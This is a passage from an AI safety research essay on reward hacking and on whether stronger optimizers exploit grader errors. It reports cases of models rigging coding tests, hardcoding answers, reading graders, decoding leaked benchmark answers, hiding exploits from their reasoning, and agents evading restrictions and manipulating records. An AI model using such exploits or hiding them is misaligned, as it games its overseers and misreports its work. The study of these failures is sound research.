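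The models had learned about the exploits from the documents, but this mostly had not made them more likely to use one before reinforcement learning. So a model can learn about an exploit and still try it too rarely for training to reinforce it. That probably explains the GPT-OSS result, and it fits the calculation above, where the exploit stays rare until the model often thinks of it. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models to behave well, so they may also have thought of the exploits and declined to use them.

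*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) trained four other open models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from the same kind of exploitable tests, and a stricter evaluator separately checked the answers. When the prompt described the exploits, the share of solutions that passed the exploitable tests rose, while the share that passed the strict check stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade the exploits delayed and somewhat reduced them but did not prevent them.

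With documents alone, all four models also learned exploits, but the most common exploit varied by model. Gemma and Llama models mostly ended the test program early, while the larger of the two Qwen models used the configuration file. The Qwen models also wrote the expected test answers directly into their code. The strict evaluator accepted these hardcoded answers because it used the same test inputs, so even the strict score overstated how many problems the Qwen models had solved.

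Hu and colleagues also found that examples can lead a model to use exploits without further training. They gave other models ten solutions to earlier problems and asked them to solve a new one. When the examples came from the Qwen model that had learned the configuration-file exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted exploits 85% of the time. It never did so when the examples came from a similar model that had gone through reinforcement learning without the documents, which suggests indirectly that reinforcement learning alone had rarely found these three exploits. GPT-5.5 copied the exploits in only 0.4% of its submissions despite its strong programming ability, so a model shown an exploit will not necessarily use it.

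A low initial rate of exploitation does not protect a model for long if its training tasks reward exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on two models that rarely exploited anything before reinforcement learning. After training on deliberately exploitable tasks, one model exploited the tests on 52% of a set of coding problems, compared with 0.5% after standard coding training. For the other model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%.

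### Exploits that models work out themselves

The clearest examples of reasoned exploits come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a range of programming and research tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It instead wrote code that searched the grading program for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that answer. The code also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

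An early version of o3 exploited the grader in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, another collection. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run. The model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea and made exploits easier to find. METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and that the software around the model was different, so access to the scoring function may not fully explain the difference.

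The model could often identify its own behavior as cheating. After the model planned the exploit on the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This is close to adversarial Goodhart, the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt.

Instructions made little difference to how often o3 planned to exploit one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports METR's results for this task. o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the largest difference from the original prompt was three runs.

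METR tested finished models, so its results cannot show whether exploitation rose gradually or suddenly in training. But models do reason about exploits during training. Rogero quotes notes written by OpenAI's models while they were being trained on coding tasks, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

Some exploits need a long plan. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, searched for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures. A model would be very unlikely to carry out these steps by chance, but the failures show that it can have the right idea and still not succeed.

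We can't always tell from a model's written reasoning whether it planned an exploit. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with documents, the Gemma model's reasoning concealed the exploit in every case they checked, and the Llama model's did so in 99.6% of cases. The two Qwen models' reasoning acknowledged the exploit about 70% of the time. Where the reasoning concealed the exploit, the model may have planned it without writing the plan down, or training may have turned it into a habit that needed no plan.

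### Acting on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) directly tests whether a model acts on what it believes about its grader. The researchers took copies of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

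In one coding task, the model could succeed only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early copy did so 40% and 24% of the time under the same two beliefs. The late copy already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

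Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training. Training that rewards exploits seems to strengthen this tendency. GPT-OSS-120B shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86.

Neither late copy had to discover the rewarded behaviour through exploration. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader can change its behaviour as soon as those beliefs change. The change may be abrupt even if the tendency to follow the grader developed gradually.

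Developers now check whether models reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

However, more capable models do not always exploit graders more often. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model exploited the tests on 37.5% of coding problems that had no legitimate solution, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Rogero describes similarly mixed results across several benchmarks, but finds that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits. Developers also train against this behaviour, so comparing released models does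 not isolate the effect of capability.

### Why learned reward models may be different

A programmed grader follows explicit rules, which a model can read in the code or remember from its training text. Pytest, the common test program in these experiments, has extensive public documentation. Programmed graders also often return only pass or fail, so training has no partial scores to guide it toward a pass. Planning therefore makes the most difference with these graders, where ordinary policy-gradient training has the most trouble.

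The rules of a learned reward model are not written down. A planning policy might guess that the model gives high scores to long, confident or flattering answers and write them on purpose, though ordinary training already finds errors of this kind. The policy would be unlikely to work out by reasoning alone that a long string of fragments such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" scores 26 points more than a good answer. It would probably have to query the reward model many times or run its own token search to find that string.

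The best-known recent failure of a learned reward model did not require the policy to plan. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of these answers, which spread the behavior further. The answers were odd but readable, and the behavior grew through repeated reinforcement.

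Language models that grade against written instructions fall between the two cases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using rewards from a model that checks answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, and evaluated the policy with three judges from different model families. They distinguish answers that fool the checker from answers that exploit a gap in the rubric. A planning policy that had read the rubric could look for such gaps much as o3 looked for weaknesses in a scoring function. To fool the checker, the policy would need to know what mistakes that particular model makes.

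Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier, which makes a bad response easier to find, to see whether planning also removes the exploration limit for learned reward models. Instead of fine-tuning the policy to give the bad response, they would describe the reward model's error in a reasoning model's prompt. The description should help only if the error makes bad responses score higher than good ones.

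## What does the gap predict for stronger optimizers?

Some reward models contain far worse errors than ordinary RLHF usually finds. The pessimistic argument is that stronger optimizers will find these errors, so nobody should extrapolate the smooth curves to stronger optimizers. The hardest part of this argument to assess is whether stronger optimizers will find the errors, because an optimizer can be stronger in several ways, and each makes different errors reachable.

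### Testing the steps

One example is enough to show that severe errors exist, no matter how researchers found it. Zhang and colleagues found such an example, a piece of gibberish that scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers. But some reward models may not have errors like this. Kwa and colleagues searched Starling for eight hours, and their best string scored only 2.6 points above ordinary responses.

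The second step seems true of long gibberish, since Bhaskar and colleagues' policy stayed readable when they trained it against a similar reward model. But it is false of some short, empty responses. Ordinary GRPO found the useless opening sentence that got a perfect score from Qwen's process reward model, and the blank answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge approved.

The third step depends on what is meant by strength.

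| What increases | Errors that come within reach | Errors that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Responses that are rare under the initial policy | Particular strings of random tokens |
| Length of training | Extreme responses at the end of a path of rising scores | Errors with no such path |
| Use of the reward model's gradients | Strings that no policy would plausibly sample | Errors that require several changes at once |
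| Planning ability | Weaknesses that a model can read about or work out | Quirks of a network that the model cannot query |

More samples help only up to a point. Suppose a training run now uses ten million samples, and that number grows tenfold each year. In five years, a run would be large enough to sample an exploit with an initial probability of one in a trillion about once. For a particular string of 20 random tokens, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴, that would take 87 years.

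Making a policy larger does not give it access to the reward model's gradients. That would require developers to add a gradient search to training, or the policy to obtain a copy of the reward model. Strings that only gradient searches have found are therefore weak evidence about what larger versions of today's training would find.

Even if the third step is wrong, the smooth curves neither rule out a collapse nor predict one.

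### How far can a clean result be extended?

For best-of-n, we can calculate how much reassurance a good result gives. Suppose researchers run best-of-60,000 on 1,000 prompts, and people read the 1,000 winning responses and find nothing terrible. If the reward model prefers terrible responses to everything else, any that turned up would have won, so there were none among all 60 million samples. With 95% confidence, their average initial probability is then below 3 in 60 million, or 1 in 20 million. (At exactly that probability, 60 million samples would miss them 5% of the time.)

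Best-of-n can multiply this probability by at most n, so it would return a terrible response at most 5% of the time at n = 1 million. The clean result therefore supports a modest extrapolation, from 10.0 nats to about 12.8. At n = 20 million (15.8 nats), the limit reaches 100% and provides no reassurance.

The same result is much less reassuring about reinforcement learning. If the initial policy gives some type of response with a probability of 1 in 20 million, a policy 10 nats away could give it up to 63% of the time.

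### Judging a safeguard by its worst input

Proponents of the argument borrow a standard from computer security, where engineers judge a safeguard by the worst input an attacker could supply. A login system that accepts one wrong password in a trillion blocks almost all random guesses, but it doesn't stop someone who knows that password.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that help train or supervise a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it is trained to optimize the helper's output, or if it understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the training goal is largely independent of the helper, as when an interpretability tool only inspects the main system for hidden objectives. Reward models are especially vulnerable to exploitation because RLHF optimizes their scores directly.

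Many optimizers fall between a random guesser and an attacker who can choose any input. Sriraman and Block's version of best-of-n, for example, limits how many times more likely any response can become. If that limit is 1,000, errors that start with a probability of one in a trillion cannot exceed one in a billion, so tests on ordinary responses give useful assurance. There is a stronger case for the worst-case standard when the optimizer has no such limit.

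### Superhuman Go programs

In games, reinforcement learning can find severe errors in a strong opponent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave described training agents to defeat one particular opponent, for example in simulated sumo wrestling. The agents often won easily by behaving in ways that looked silly but exploited a flaw in the opponent.

Gleave and other researchers later attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

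In 2024, members of the team reported testing three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions from known attacks, the second alternated between new attacks and retraining, and the third replaced the program's network with one of a different design. Newly trained adversaries still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the respective defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring strategy.

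The adversaries learned from their own games, so reinforcement learning can find severe errors without using the opponent's gradients. But their training differed from RLHF in two ways. They started from scratch, with no pretrained policy to keep them near human play, and they trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, so partial progress earned wins early on. The Go result is therefore closer to the experiments that changed the starting point or target of training than to ordinary RLHF.

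The defences also show that a system can be excellent on average and still have errors that are hard to remove. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, while a reward model's developers need human judgment even to decide which responses are errors.

### Can developers notice the errors and filter them out?

Gibberish is easy to recognize. The best string for Starling has a perplexity of about 24,000 under Llama 2, so a simple filter could reject it. Developers can also read a few responses during training and return to an earlier copy of the policy if it has started to write nonsense. The failed run wastes computing power, but they don't have to release the resulting policy.

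Training may also tend toward solutions near the initial policy, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, but this protects less against exploits that receive higher reward than ordinary answers.

With a filter in place, the optimizer searches for the highest-scoring response that passes it. Li and colleagues' judge approved many wrong answers that consisted only of the word "Okay" and a comma, which no filter for improbable text would reject. A rule against very short answers would stop that exploit, but developers would first need to know the exploit existed.

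The most harmful errors may also look like good work. A persuasive answer with a hidden mistake may get a higher gold reward than obvious garbage and still do more damage, because garbage does little harm if everyone notices it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, raised a related concern in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces the lectures by summarizing his argument that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that he gave the example of agents that respond to penalties by hiding their cheating better.

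Christiano also discussed a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he says the agents cheated to get a good grade and manipulated records. According to Fakti.bg, about 1,200 agents shared a communication channel, and some 700 took part in the attack.

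The incident shows that agents can carry out elaborate plans to get a high score. But it involved a cybersecurity test, so it is weak evidence about the strange errors of a learned reward model. It is more relevant to the claim that developers will notice exploits in time. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites research in which some ways of monitoring a model's work led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot, and it is asking for test environments where researchers can study this.

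### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Another reply to the pessimistic argument is that a reward model needs to be accurate only for responses the current policy might give. If the policy finds an exploit, responses that use it appear in the next set of comparisons. People mark them as worse, and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments, so each round makes a little more optimization safe.

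On this view, a fragile reward model mainly makes training more expensive. Optimists add that this cost may fall, because larger models tend to learn more from each judgment. The policy is the finished product, so even terrible errors in the last reward model don't matter if the policy never exploits them.

Gleave accepted much of this reasoning in a 2023 discussion but described two situations where it could fail. In the first, the pretrained model already has harmful goals. Correcting those goals might take a lot of reinforcement learning, perhaps a tenth as many training steps as pretraining. Gleave argued that developers cannot do that much without causing reward hacking, so they never try.

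In the second situation, the pretrained model is harmless, but developers want it to do a task much better than any human. What it learned from human text is not enough for that, so it needs many more steps of reinforcement learning. New human judgments for all those steps would cost too much, so developers would rely on a reward model, and the policy would exploit it. Gleave thought a more robust reward model would help much more in this situation than in the first.

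If developers avoid long runs because they expect reward hacking, RLHF's good record partly reflects their caution. We can't assume the same methods would work as well in the long runs they avoided.

Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, many of these tasks were malformed or impossible, so they mainly trained models to try cheating. This fits Gleave's prediction that large amounts of reinforcement learning lead to reward hacking. However, the graders were mostly programs, not learned reward models.

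Gleave also suggested a way to retrain more safely. Developers would train the policy against the current reward model, collect human judgments of its responses, then restore the policy's last checkpoint and train it again with a corrected reward model. They would move on to the next stage only after people approved of the result. If each stage took three attempts on average, training would cost about three times as much, which Gleave called a "robustness tax".

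Wolf and colleagues got better results with restarted policies, which supports going back. Restarting removes the exploit from the policy as well as correcting the reward model.

All of these methods require people to recognize bad responses. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano calls RLHF "extremely difficult to scale" and says it "will probably break down at some point". He predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development very hard to follow and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. Retraining would then replace one learned judge's errors with another's unless the second judge had different weaknesses.

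### Does a capable agent look for its grader's mistakes?

The argument so far assumes that a stronger optimizer seeks a high score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that a capable agent need not do this. He calls robust grading, which means trying to build a grader that withstands a search for high scores, "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

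Turner's example is an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. If some plan would confuse the person into giving an enormous estimate, the agent wants to find it. An agent that cares about the diamonds themselves has no reason to choose that plan, because it produces none. Turner thinks training could produce the second kind of agent even with an imperfect grader.

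The number of plans an agent considers also matters. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors. The plan it chooses is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average if it compares three plans, and by about 6 if it compares a billion. An agent that thinks of a few sensible plans is therefore much less affected by errors in its estimates than one that searches every possible plan.

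Participants in an online discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, disagreed about whether real agents would avoid such a search. One argued that the planner is only one part of an agent and serves what the whole agent wants, so an agent with good values and a little self-awareness would not use its planner to look for plans that fool those values. Another could not think of any realistic design for a powerful reinforcement learning agent that would avoid searching for such plans.

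Training could produce an agent that wants good results or one that wants good grades. Both earn the same reward while the grader is accurate, but the grade-seeking agent earns more when the grader makes mistakes that the policy can find. Frequent mistakes of this kind therefore make Turner's hopeful case less likely. Mistakes that the policy never finds during training give neither agent an advantage.

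An experiment at Anthropic, described by Astral Codex Ten, gives mixed evidence. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many tasks, but it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, when the researchers said that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

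So a model can learn to pursue grades in some situations without pursuing them everywhere. This limits the damage outside graded tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the model to behave well in further training, where a grader is always present.

Turner's argument also does not apply to best-of-n, tree search or gradient search, because these methods choose responses by their scores, regardless of the underlying policy's goals.

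### Learning faces and maximizing a face score

Generated faces raise the same issue in a simpler setting. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace questioned the claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could make an AI system pursue a terrible future. She replied that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but AI systems trained on faces don't make that kind of mistake. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits looked obviously abnormal to her, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She thought that if AI systems learned human values as well as they learn faces, they might carry out her values better than she does.

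One critic replied that an AI system that can produce typical faces has not passed the relevant test. The critic wanted to see the image that a system rates as the most facelike possible, and expected it not to look human. Others answered that image generators do not work by maximizing such a rating. The most typical output of one well-known face generator is an ordinary human face.

The two sides were discussing different calculations. Some image generators use a classifier as a guide. They aim to sample an image x with a probability proportional to

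p(x) · c(x)ʷ

where p(x) is the generator's own probability for the image, c(x) is the classifier's estimate of the chance that it shows a face, and w is the strength of the guidance. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), if the reward is log c and β is 1/w. With w = 0, the system simply samples what the generator has learned, as in Grace's examples. As w grows without limit, the system looks for the highest-scoring image, as in the critic's test.

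Suppose a distorted image is e⁵⁰⁰ times less probable than a portrait under the generator. The classifier assigns a 99% probability that the portrait shows a face and 100% that the distorted image does. The distorted image's advantage in log c is only 0.01, so w would have to reach about 50,000 before the two became equally likely. Unlike log c, a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. With β = 0.05, a lead of 26 points offsets 520 nats, enough to favour a response e⁵⁰⁰ times less probable.

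Grace's examples are therefore good evidence that learned models can reproduce ordinary cases and that staying close to those cases gives sensible results. They don't show that the highest-scoring case is sensible, which is the concern when an optimizer selects for score.

Some face generators also learn from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real faces from generated ones. Both networks keep learning, so the discriminator can correct its mistakes as the generator exploits them. One participant in the debate predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning and the generator continued, the faces would become strange. Testing this would take few resources, and the setup closely resembles training a policy against a fixed reward model.

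### The same reward model and the same number of queries

Researchers have mostly tested different search methods on different reward models, with very different amounts of computation. A fairer experiment would use one reward model and one set of prompts, and give each method the same number of queries. The methods should include best-of-n, step-by-step search, gradient-guided token search, a planning agent that can query the reward model, and GRPO from both an ordinary starting point and a shuffled vocabulary.

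With ten million queries, best-of-60,000 can cover about 167 prompts. GRPO with 512 responses per step can run for about 19,500 steps. A gradient search that tests 512 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds can produce about 20 strings, not counting the computation of the gradients. The researchers would need to report results both per prompt and for the whole budget, because training, unlike best-of-n, can reuse an exploit on many prompts.

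People who don't know which method produced each response should then rate its quality. If the methods that can search beyond ordinary text get much worse ratings at equal proxy reward, that would support the limited-search explanation over gradual failure. If a method reaches higher proxy reward but its ratings are no worse than other methods' at the same reward, it would just be a faster optimizer.

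### Wider exploration and planted exploits

A second experiment would train several policies against the same reward model with increasing amounts of exploration. Under the gradual view, gold reward plotted against proxy reward should follow roughly the same curve in every run. Under the limited-search view, some of the more exploratory runs should suddenly depart from that curve.

Researchers should plot every run separately because an average could hide a few collapses. A few smooth runs would not rule out collapses, because if one run in ten collapses, researchers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

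Researchers could also extend the earlier planted-exploit test by varying the exploit's initial frequency from one in 100 to one in a billion. If the main obstacle is finding the exploit, collapse should come later as the frequency falls, and should become rare once the exploit is unlikely to appear even once in the run. If the exploit takes over equally often at every frequency, the policy can probably reach it through a series of smaller changes that each raise the score.

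### Looking for sudden drops as planning improves

To test the effect of planning, researchers would need models that differ in planning ability but have the same grader, tasks and amount of training. The limited-search view predicts that true quality will fall sharply once a model can work out an exploit and carry it out. If better planning mainly helps models do the task properly, true quality should keep rising.

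This question is hard to answer with existing benchmarks because their results depend so much on the test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Another benchmark, CheatBench, left a file with the answer where the model could find it and did not explicitly forbid using it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the most honest model in that test, also an OpenAI Astra model, cheated in 48.2% of trials. Comparing models across the two benchmarks would reflect differences between the tests more than differences in planning ability.

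A sudden drop could occur even if planning ability improved gradually. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, the whole exploit works in 0.08% of attempts. At 90% per step, it works in 12%, and at 97%, in 54%. Researchers who measured only whether the whole exploit worked would see it appear abruptly.

Developers could instead measure how often models complete each step of an exploit, and use weaker models' results to predict when the whole exploit will start to work. If the predictions hold for stronger models, developers could anticipate the drop in true quality even though true quality shows no earlier sign of it. If the predictions fail, the stronger models may have found a different exploit, or may not be using the original one even though they can.
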